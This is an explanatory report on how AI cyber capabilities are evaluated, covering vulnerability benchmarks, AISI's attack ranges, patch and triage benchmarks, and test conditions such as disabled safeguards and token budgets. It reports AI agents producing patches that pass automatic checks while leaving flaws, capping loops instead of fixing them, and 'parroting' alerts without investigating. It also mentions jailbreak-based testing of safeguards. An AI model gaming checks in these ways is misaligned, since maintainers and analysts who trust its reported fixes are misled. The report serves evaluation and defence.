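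*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) uses both kinds of test. In one, the model reads source code and decides whether each function is vulnerable. In the other, it sees no code but has valid user accounts on a running web application and a set of specialised testing agents that together cover 14 types of flaw. The study excludes attacks on the network, staff and physical equipment. Its applications run locally and start each test in the same state, so one agent's changes cannot affect the next. Its lists of known flaws are based on manual exploitation.

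The user accounts matter because testers can find many serious web flaws only after logging in. For example, a tester normally needs two accounts to show that one customer can read another's orders.

Matching reports to known flaws is harder without the source code, because a tester can't name the faulty file and function, only the address that receives the request, the input that causes trouble and the result. Suppose four pages of an application share one faulty search function, and the application has nine other flaws. The evaluator could list the search flaw once, for a total of 10 flaws, or once per page, for 13. An agent that finds only the search flaw, on all four pages, has a recall of 1/10 (10%) under the first rule and 4/13 (31%) under the second.

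The evaluator also has to handle duplicates and unlisted flaws. Suppose the list has 20 flaws and the agent files 18 reports:

- 9 describe different flaws on the list.
- 3 repeat flaws that the agent has already reported.
- 6 match nothing on the list, but a reviewer reproduces one of these and confirms that it is a new flaw.

Recall is 9/20, or 45%. Removing duplicates leaves 15 reports, of which 10 are real and 5 are false positives, so precision is 67%.

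One run is also not enough to evaluate an agent fully. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compares several penetration-testing agents by recall and false positives. None reported every known vulnerability in a single run. Recall rose substantially over repeated runs, even though the agents kept no memory between runs. But some agents accumulated so many false positives that repeated testing might be impractical. In the example above, a second run might find 4 more listed flaws and raise 5 new false alarms, which would increase recall from 45% to 65% but reduce precision from 67% to 58% (14 of 24).

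A single success rate also doesn't show where an agent fails. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) therefore uses 70 web vulnerabilities to score separately whether an agent identifies the target flaw and whether it can exploit it. Two agents that each exploit 20 flaws would have the same pass rate, but if one identified 60 flaws and the other 25, the first would need better attack tools and the second would need to search better. The identification score is a form of recall, so readers also need the number of false reports.

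### When a proof misleads the grader

Fan and colleagues regard security tasks as unusually easy to grade, because a program can check whether the agent recovered a hidden string or gained higher privileges. Nobody has to judge a written report, but the check can still be wrong. If it tests whether the agent can log in as an administrator, it would pass an agent that found the password in a leftover set-up file instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An agent that did exploit the flaw would fail if the grader looked for a change to one particular database record and the agent changed another.

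Evaluators can catch many such errors before testing any model by checking that an agent that does nothing always fails and that a working exploit written by an expert always passes. After the tests, they can read the successful attempts to find shortcuts and the failed ones to find valid attacks that the grader rejected. Corrections can raise or lower scores, so results from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable.

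A proof of concept can run successfully even when the application is not vulnerable in real use. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a proof of concept for each one on a local copy of the application. Many of the reports were still false positives. Some of the flaws could be exploited only in the test environment, and others were not vulnerabilities in the context of the particular application. The agents had set up the local copies themselves, so a mistake in the set-up could create the weakness that the proof then demonstrated. Evaluators can reduce this risk by installing the application themselves, with the settings that its operators use.

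A stricter rule about evidence can instead cause a system to miss real vulnerabilities. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that reports only findings it can prove. On one deliberately vulnerable practice website, it launched 245 specialised agents and reported 27 findings in about three and a half hours. On a similar website with a known SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to the database, it again launched 245 agents but confirmed nothing. The system followed its rule, but a customer would have received a clean report on a vulnerable site.

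### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, AISI published results from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

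In both ranges, the agent starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it loses no points for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May, including some from a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
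| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not reported |

The increase from 3 to 6 completed attempts could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The Wilson intervals are wide, at about 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, and AISI described the newer checkpoint as stronger.

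Cooling Tower also shows how a long attack can hide an agent's abilities. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators who want to test that skill can add a second starting position beyond the office network.

### Scoring one attack by steps and by goal

If an agent completes the first 22 steps of The Last Ones and then gets stuck, evaluators could score the attempt in at least three ways.

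| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 22/32 | 69% |
| Expert time completed, if the first 22 steps take 8 of the 20 hours | 8/20 | 40% |
| Final goal | Not reached | 0% |

The 8 hours in the second row is assumed for illustration. If the later steps are harder, counting every step equally overstates how close the agent came to finishing.

A company that wants to know whether an agent could take over its network should check whether the agent reaches the final goal. Intermediate steps, such as ExploitBench's tiers, are more useful to a developer that wants an early warning.

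Scoring by steps and scoring by final goal can also lead to different comparisons between models. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April and that Opus 4.6 completed 16. Their scores are 69% and 50% by steps, but 30% and 0% by final goal.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attempts with seven incomplete ones. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps across all ten, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. The incomplete attempts therefore got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6's average, and most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts it finished.

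The final-goal score can jump even when the agent improves only slightly. If an agent has the same chance, q, of completing each of the 32 steps and cannot retry, its chance of completing them all is q³². A 30% completion rate requires q to be about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of successful attacks. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so these values of q are only illustrative.

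Counting steps works only if the evaluators know the route. An agent that found a shortcut past 10 of the 32 steps and still took over the network would score 69%, the same as the agent that got stuck. In a network with no planned route, evaluators have no steps to count.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a network of this kind called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results, published on 1 December.

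Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's Windows network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches each machine for signs of attack.

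The agent starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and access to the network, but no login details for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. The evaluators tell the agent only the goal.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
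|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Excluding that run is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only lower the score to 92%. The lower limits of the Wilson intervals are about 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra (12 out of 12) and 74% for GPT-6 Astra (11 out of 11), so even a cautious reading puts both models far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

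The results surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The most important caveat is that a mistake in the router's configuration let the agent reach protected internal services from the beginning. AISI had intended it to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The runs therefore measure what the models can do once an attacker has a foothold in the network, though without any login details. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

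The endpoint protection ran automatically, but the company had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms or disconnect machines. At the median time, a real team would have had 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether it would have noticed depends on how much noise the attack made, and the agent had no security team to hide from in this test.

Help Net Security lists several other conditions that limit the result:

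- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance from the released versions.
- AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security, because they worked badly inside the simulation. This group includes Credential Guard, which protects login secrets on a machine.
- The software had patches only from before September 2026, so the machines lacked any later fixes.
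- The goal was narrow. The agent did not have to steal research data, disrupt the company or keep its access afterwards.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations also use cloud services to manage logins and security.

The range could be harder to attack than a real company in some ways. Zero Energy had no users to make mistakes and no old, half-forgotten systems like those companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggested the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Mathur adds that the models had no internet access, so they could not look up advice or download new tools. AISI also thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It did not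 measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Most of these conditions applied to all three models, so they do not explain why the two Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test is therefore strong evidence of a large improvement between models, but weaker evidence that they could break into real companies. Haigh said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

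### FrontierCyber and real systems

AISI's mistaken forecast illustrates a general problem with tests that have no planted route. If an agent fails such a test, it may not have been good enough, or the system may have had no weakness that it could reach. When evaluators plant a flaw, they know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is.

Irregular has to deal with this problem throughout FrontierCyber, its benchmark of real phones, routers, databases and other systems. It spent six months building the first version, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the agent where to look. It defines each challenge by three things:

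- **The environment** is the system under attack, including its version, settings and defences. Adding one browser extension can open a new way in.
- **The objective** is the result the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a phone restarts.
- **The configuration** sets the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget.

In one challenge, the agent starts from an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the Downloads folder. It can use any route. To succeed, it must recover a hidden value available only if it has achieved the objective, so grading doesn't require a description of the correct attack.

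Some challenges use old software with known flaws instead of current versions, and Irregular labels these separately.

#### Credit for incomplete attacks

An agent may find a real vulnerability without reaching the objective. Because Irregular cannot list the steps in advance, it places markers in the system that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. These include unique files, unusual database entries and strings of text that appear nowhere else.

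On a phone, for example, Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone. If an agent that is supposed to work through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. It may have found a new vulnerability, even if it never reaches the objective.

Markers detect only the kinds of progress that their designers anticipated, and this one works only if evaluators can read the model's reasoning. Experts therefore also review the attempts and can give separate credit for identifying a promising part of the system, finding a real flaw or building part of an exploit. A scoring agent helps them read the records, following standards drawn from attempts that experts have graded. It cannot mark a challenge as solved without the hidden value or other objective proof.

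#### Rating difficulty before the attack

Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular predicts how hard it will be and labels it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction takes into account:

- the programming language, the complexity of the system and how much of the code the agent can read
- how closely people have already examined the software, and how often they have found flaws in it
- the agent's starting privileges and the ways it can interact with the system
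- the likely number of steps in a successful attack, and the strength of the defences

For a phone or other device, Irregular starts from the most similar software it can rate, such as a browser for an attack through a web link. It then adjusts the rating for how the attacker gets in, what the attacker is trying to do and the device's settings. After the tests, it compares its predictions with what the models achieved.

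The first detailed results suggest that the predictions are still rough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates should fall steadily from Easy to Elite if the difficulty labels are accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance could explain some of this if each level contains few challenges. Irregular acknowledges that individual difficulty predictions can be wrong and judges a model across the whole suite. GPT-6 Astra's improvement is still clear, since it beat Sol at every level where either model solved any challenges. But the label alone is not enough to conclude that solving a Hard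 challenge is more impressive than solving a Medium one.

Irregular can use such results to correct its difficulty ratings, but this risks circular reasoning. If it moves a challenge from Hard to Easy because GPT-6 Astra solved it, the new rating is not independent evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular could avoid this by adjusting the ratings with one group of models and using the adjusted ratings to assess another.

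## Testing repair, detection and response

A patch is harder to test than an attack. A captured flag shows that an attack worked, but a patch that blocks the evaluator's attack may leave the flaw open to others. Defenders also have to tell real alarms from false ones and stop intruders who have already got in, and each of these tasks needs its own scoring method.

### A patch that stops only the known crash

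Suppose an agent has to repair the image library that copies a picture's title into a 256-byte space without checking the title's length. The proof of concept is a JPEG file with a 4,000-byte title. The library also reads PNG files, using the same faulty function. The agent might write any of these four patches.

| Patch | Known JPEG file | PNG file with a 4,000-byte title | JPEG file with a 256-byte title | Ordinary image |
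|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit titles to 255 bytes in the JPEG reader | Safe | Overflows | Safe | Works |
| Limit titles to 256 bytes in the shared function | Safe | Safe | Overflows | Works |
| Ignore all titles | Safe | Safe | Safe | Title missing |
| Limit titles to 255 bytes in the shared function | Safe | Safe | Safe | Works |

The second patch fails because C programs add one byte to mark the end of text, so a 256-byte title needs 257 bytes. An evaluator who reran only the original JPEG file would accept all four patches, although only the last is correct. To reject the other three, the evaluator needs variants of the attack and a test that ordinary titles still appear.

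### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested repair on a large scale. For about 143 hours, seven autonomous systems searched open-source projects in C and Java for planted flaws and tried to patch them. To avoid contamination, the organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a patch earned up to 6 points and a proof of concept up to 2, because a patch is worth more to a maintainer. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of concept from all seven teams. In the image-library example, another team's PNG file would have shown that the patch protected only the JPEG reader.

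According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones found, though the announcement describes them as 68% of the flaws identified. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, which would put the shares at 77% found and 61% patched. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so they overstate what a user could expect from any one of them.

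The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

The ranking depended heavily on reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, partly because the systems in second and third place stopped working before the end. Several of the study's authors are from Georgia Tech, which also supplied members of the winning team, but the study openly reports that team's system failures.

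Zhang and colleagues also tested how reliable automatic checks are. They gave two simple agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of concept and crash report for each of the 63 flaws. If a patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the proof of concept and passed its functional tests, two people reviewed the patch by hand.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted |
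|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 53 (84%) | 33 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent | 57 (90%) | 31 (49%) |

One rejected patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, but it also changed where harmless links pointed. When the bug was an infinite loop, agents often limited the number of repetitions and left the cause in place.

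Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But the experiment shows that checking patches only with a build, a proof of concept and the project's own tests can overstate repair ability by more than 30 percentage points. Reviewing the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which is too slow to repeat for every new model.

### How CWE-bench grades a patch

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to build better automatic checks. Its 250 tasks span eight programming languages and cover 185 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. For each task, the team took a real open-source project with a published vulnerability and injected new vulnerabilities into it.

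The agent receives the code and a description of the system and the attackers it may face. Nobody tells it what type of flaw to look for, where to look or how many places need fixing. It has one hour and no internet access. The score for an attempt is

R = S × F

where S is 1 if the patch blocks the evaluators' exploits and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the program's functionality tests still pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that blocks every exploit by disabling a feature therefore scores zero, as does one that fixes three of four vulnerable places.

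The team confirmed that the checks accepted a reference patch and rejected both the unmodified program and the published patch for the original vulnerability, which a model might have memorised. AI judges then examined agents' patches, and people reviewed the cases where the judges and the checks disagreed. If an incomplete patch had passed, the team added another attack. If a check had rejected a correct patch for being built differently from the reference, the team replaced that check with a test of the program's behaviour. The final scores did not include the judges' verdicts.

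The table shows five of the eleven models tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The Wilson interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 61% to 73%, which is too wide to rank the top four. Google DeepMind has since reported 71.0% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is also within that interval. Its table lists GPT-6 Astra at 68% instead of 64.2%, so the two sets of results probably come from different set-ups.

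Pass@4 is less useful to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker who tries four exploits can see which one worked, but a maintainer with four patches doesn't have the evaluators' hidden checks to identify the good one. The share of tasks that a model repairs every time is a better guide to whether a maintainer can rely on the model. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest pass@4 in the table but ranks first by this measure, with 138 of the 250 tasks (55%) against 132 (53%) for Opus 5.5.

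CWE-bench doesn't measure false alarms, because every project contains a flaw and an agent never has to conclude that the code is sound. An agent can also make needless changes without penalty unless they break a test. An attempt counts as a failure if the model's safeguards block the task, so a score may understate what the model can do.

Collinear AI, the company behind the benchmark, sells evaluations and training environments to AI developers. It has publicly released 100 of the tasks with their checks and kept 150 private. The average model's scores on the two sets differed by only 2.7 percentage points. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation.

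### Google's 47.2%

Google published a much lower figure for its specialised security model, from an earlier version of the benchmark. Collinear AI (2026) launched CWE-bench in September with 100 tasks covering 54 types of flaw. In one task, a program failed to cancel access tokens in several ways. Three of four leading agents fixed the publicly documented failures but missed a new one that the evaluators had added, and all three scored zero.

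Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a pass@1 of 47.2% for 3.8 Flash Cyber and 47.8% for "a leading frontier model" that costs significantly more. That model was probably Anthropic's Fable 5, which Collinear AI ranked first with 47%.

The gap of 0.6 percentage points is less than one task in 100. A score of 47 out of 100 has a Wilson interval of about 38% to 57%. The result therefore supports Google's claim that a cheaper model can compete, but it cannot show which model is better. Google also cites an unpublished comparison of patches for Chrome. The rise from 47% in September to 67% in November does not measure two months of progress, because the tasks changed as well as the models.

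### Sorting real alerts from false ones

The AI Cyber Challenge also included a small test of triage. The organisers sent the systems 13 reports from code-analysis tools, of which 8 described real flaws and 5 were false. The best system judged 10 correctly, according to Zhang and colleagues. A system that called every report real would have scored 8, so this is weak evidence of skill. Some teams accepted a report only if they had a matching proof of concept. This let them confirm real flaws but gave them no way to dismiss false reports.

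Most of the alerts that security teams receive about suspicious network activity may be harmless. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real. A system that dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time but misses all 10 real ones. A system that escalates 9 of the real alerts and 50 of the false ones has 90% recall but only 15% precision (9/59). On a benchmark with 500 real and 500 false alerts, the second system would have about 95% precision at the same error rates. Evaluators therefore need to report the proportion of real alerts in the test, or buyers will expect far too few false alarms.

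*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark in which an agent must dismiss or escalate each alert. The cases include attacks and harmless activity. The agent has to search the company's surrounding records for evidence, as a human analyst would.

An agent can reach the right verdict without investigating anything. If an alert warns that an employee's account may have been stolen, the agent can repeat the warning and recommend escalation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls this "alert parroting". The benchmark has 794 test cases derived from 129 patterns of past incidents, and experts have confirmed what an investigator should find in the simulated attacks. The grader assumes that nothing happened until the agent disproves this with concrete evidence that was not in the alert. In the stolen-account example, that evidence might be a login from an unfamiliar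 machine followed by a large download.

This is a form of recall that uses a list of facts instead of a list of vulnerabilities. Each incident pattern produced about six of the 794 cases on average, so the cases are not independent.

### Following an attacker through the logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests a longer investigation. It uses security logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment, stored in 57 database tables. The paper uses expert-written detection rules to build graphs that connect related evidence, then uses language models to turn pairs of points on the graphs into 7,542 questions. In each question, one point supplies the background and the other is the answer.

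For instance, an agent might be given an alert about a malicious file and asked which account the attacker used to deliver it. It would have to query one table to identify the affected machine, another to see who had logged in, and perhaps a third to rule out legitimate users. Because the answer is a specific point on the graph, evaluators don't have to judge a written report.

The best model in the 2025 paper earned a reward of 0.606 out of 1. That result predates every model released in 2026, so it is little evidence of current ability. The format also helps the agent, which can tell from each question that there is something to find and what kind of answer to look for, while a real analyst may not know which question to ask.

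*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes harmless scenarios as well as attacks. Its results on laboratory data are uneven. The F1 scores for lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one machine to another, include four 0s and one 1. Scores this extreme suggest that the category has very few cases. The benchmark also has no attacks designed to deceive the investigating model, although a real intruder who expected an AI analyst would have good reason to try deception.

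### Trials on live government systems

A benchmark has a list of correct answers but only imitates a working organisation. Two British trials had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute describes a two-week test on a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live version but no real users or data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work. Staff used AI models in three ways:

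- **Reading the source code.** This produced the most reports labelled high or critical, but many described flaws that were minor or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to set up and took the most staff time in the end, because experienced engineers had to check the reports.
- **Autonomous probing.** An agent explored the running system by itself and tried to obtain data it should not have been able to read.
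- **Working with a researcher.** A security expert approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found a serious, previously unnoticed misconfiguration. By chaining five steps, an ordinary user could exploit it to reach other users' data without those users doing anything. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

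The trial also tested detection, which most cyber ranges leave out. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI does not say what share of the agent's actions the better system flagged, or how many false alarms it normally raises, so readers cannot calculate its recall or precision.

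The other trial covered nine government organisations. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams used AI to search the government's public code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department. Participants recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding.

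In one case, an outsider could make a project's automated build system run commands by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The outsider might then have been able to steal the system's access tokens and tamper with the code behind an important public service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 weaknesses.

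The £32 excludes staff time, and the organisations already knew about and had mitigated some of the findings. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre does not say how many findings were new, or how many reports reviewers rejected. It warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that each confirmed flaw still has to go through the normal process for writing and installing a patch.

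It also concludes that the choice of model matters less than how a team uses it. The trial is limited evidence for this, since each team built its own tools and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But on CWE-bench, models in the same harness scored from 42.0% to 66.1%. The two results are compatible if many models can spot suspicious code but fewer can repair it completely.

### How far defensive testing lags

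*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argued in February that defensive benchmarks did not test whether agents could find flaws across a whole project, and that patching benchmarks covered too few types of flaw. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) found that common security benchmarks covered application security far more than security operations, the work of monitoring and responding to attacks.

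The shortage of repair tests has since eased. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare eight repair benchmarks, including their own, and seven date from 2026. Two of them, CWE-bench and CyberGym-E2E, require agents to search whole projects without a description of the flaw. Most of the others provide hints, and several cover only memory errors, which are easy to check automatically.

Developers have been slower to use such tests. Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for defence, including patching, but its model card has no separate score for patching. Most of the card's results concern triggering or exploiting flaws. It also reports scores for two defensive skills, 55.3% on threat intelligence and 33% on malware analysis, and includes one test of the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it.

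The larger gap is in realism. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises CyberSOCEval, a 2025 benchmark for security operations, for largely reducing the work to multiple-choice questions. In OrgForge-IT's own test, agents search 51 days of simulated company records for signs of a malicious employee. But these records are fixed, like the logs in ExCyTIn-Bench, so the agent cannot stop the attack and the attacker cannot react to discovery. Offensive tests have already moved on to current software and to networks without planted weaknesses.

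AISI could test response by adding a defending agent to a range such as Zero Energy. A defender that needed six hours to notice the intruder and isolate the right machine would have been too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run there but in time to stop a typical one. The score would have to include harm to legitimate users, since a defender could stop any attack by disconnecting every machine.

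## Running the test: access, budget, tools and isolation

Two evaluators can give the same tasks to the same model and get very different scores if one switches off the model's safeguards, allows it twenty times as many tokens or supplies better tools. These conditions affect tests of repair and detection as much as tests of attack.

### Testing without safeguards

With the developer's permission, an evaluator can switch off the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. Refusals are trained into the model itself, so removing them requires a differently trained version.

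The UK institute tests with the classifiers off to measure a model's full capability, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this practice as common. Microsoft instead ran the public benchmarks on the release version of its small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with safety training in place. Microsoft says it set the model to favour caution when a request is ambiguous. Refusals may therefore account for some of the model's failures on CVE-Bench, where it scored 31.4%, and on ExploitGym.

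The way an evaluator counts refusals can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with safeguards off. With safeguards on, it refuses 60 tasks and solves 16 of the other 40. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures reports 16%, which is roughly what an ordinary user would get. One who excludes refusals reports 16 out of 40, or 40%, the same score as with safeguards off, so the safeguards seem to have had no effect.

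A score obtained without safeguards is still relevant to the public model, because it shows what someone could do after getting past them. It also applies to approved customers with fewer restrictions and to anyone who steals the model. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires a separate test. Microsoft built an automated attacker that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, in which someone tries to talk a model out of its restrictions. Microsoft does not publish the share of attacks that worked, so readers cannot tell how far the safeguards reduce the risk.

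### How success grows with tokens

Evaluators stop an agent when it reaches a limit on tokens, turns, time or money. Until late 2025, raising the limit rarely changed the result, because agents lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with Irregular in March 2026, found that models from November 2025 kept solving more tasks as the limit rose, while older models gained less. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

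Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion.

At the 50-million limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 for one model.

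Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rise with time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

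More tokens don't improve results on every benchmark. Every model that AISI tested on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

### Why AISI keeps a low cap

AISI nevertheless limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard cyber suite. The fixed limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones. It also keeps the tasks hard enough for AISI to calculate a time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate.

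To find that length, evaluators need some tasks on which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time. When AISI published these results in May 2026, its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Even under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. If AISI lifted the cap for the whole suite, the best models would solve nearly everything in it, and their success rate would not drop to 80% at any task length.

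The capped figure is useful for tracking change over time, but it understates what a model can do. AISI later estimated the horizon of leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second estimate is longer than the longest task in the May suite, so it probably relies on extrapolation. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, beyond which more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks.

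Irregular suggests choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator tries three limits on a hard task:

| Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $50 |
| $10 | 30% | $33 |
| $40 | 36% | $111 |

Most attempts end too early at the lowest limit, while at the highest, much of the money goes on attempts that went wrong long before. The middle limit is best for estimating what attacks would cost a criminal with many possible targets. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the highest limit, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay $111.

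### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can also use the budget for repeated attempts. If a system finds a flaw in 30% of single runs, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one run finds it is about 83%.

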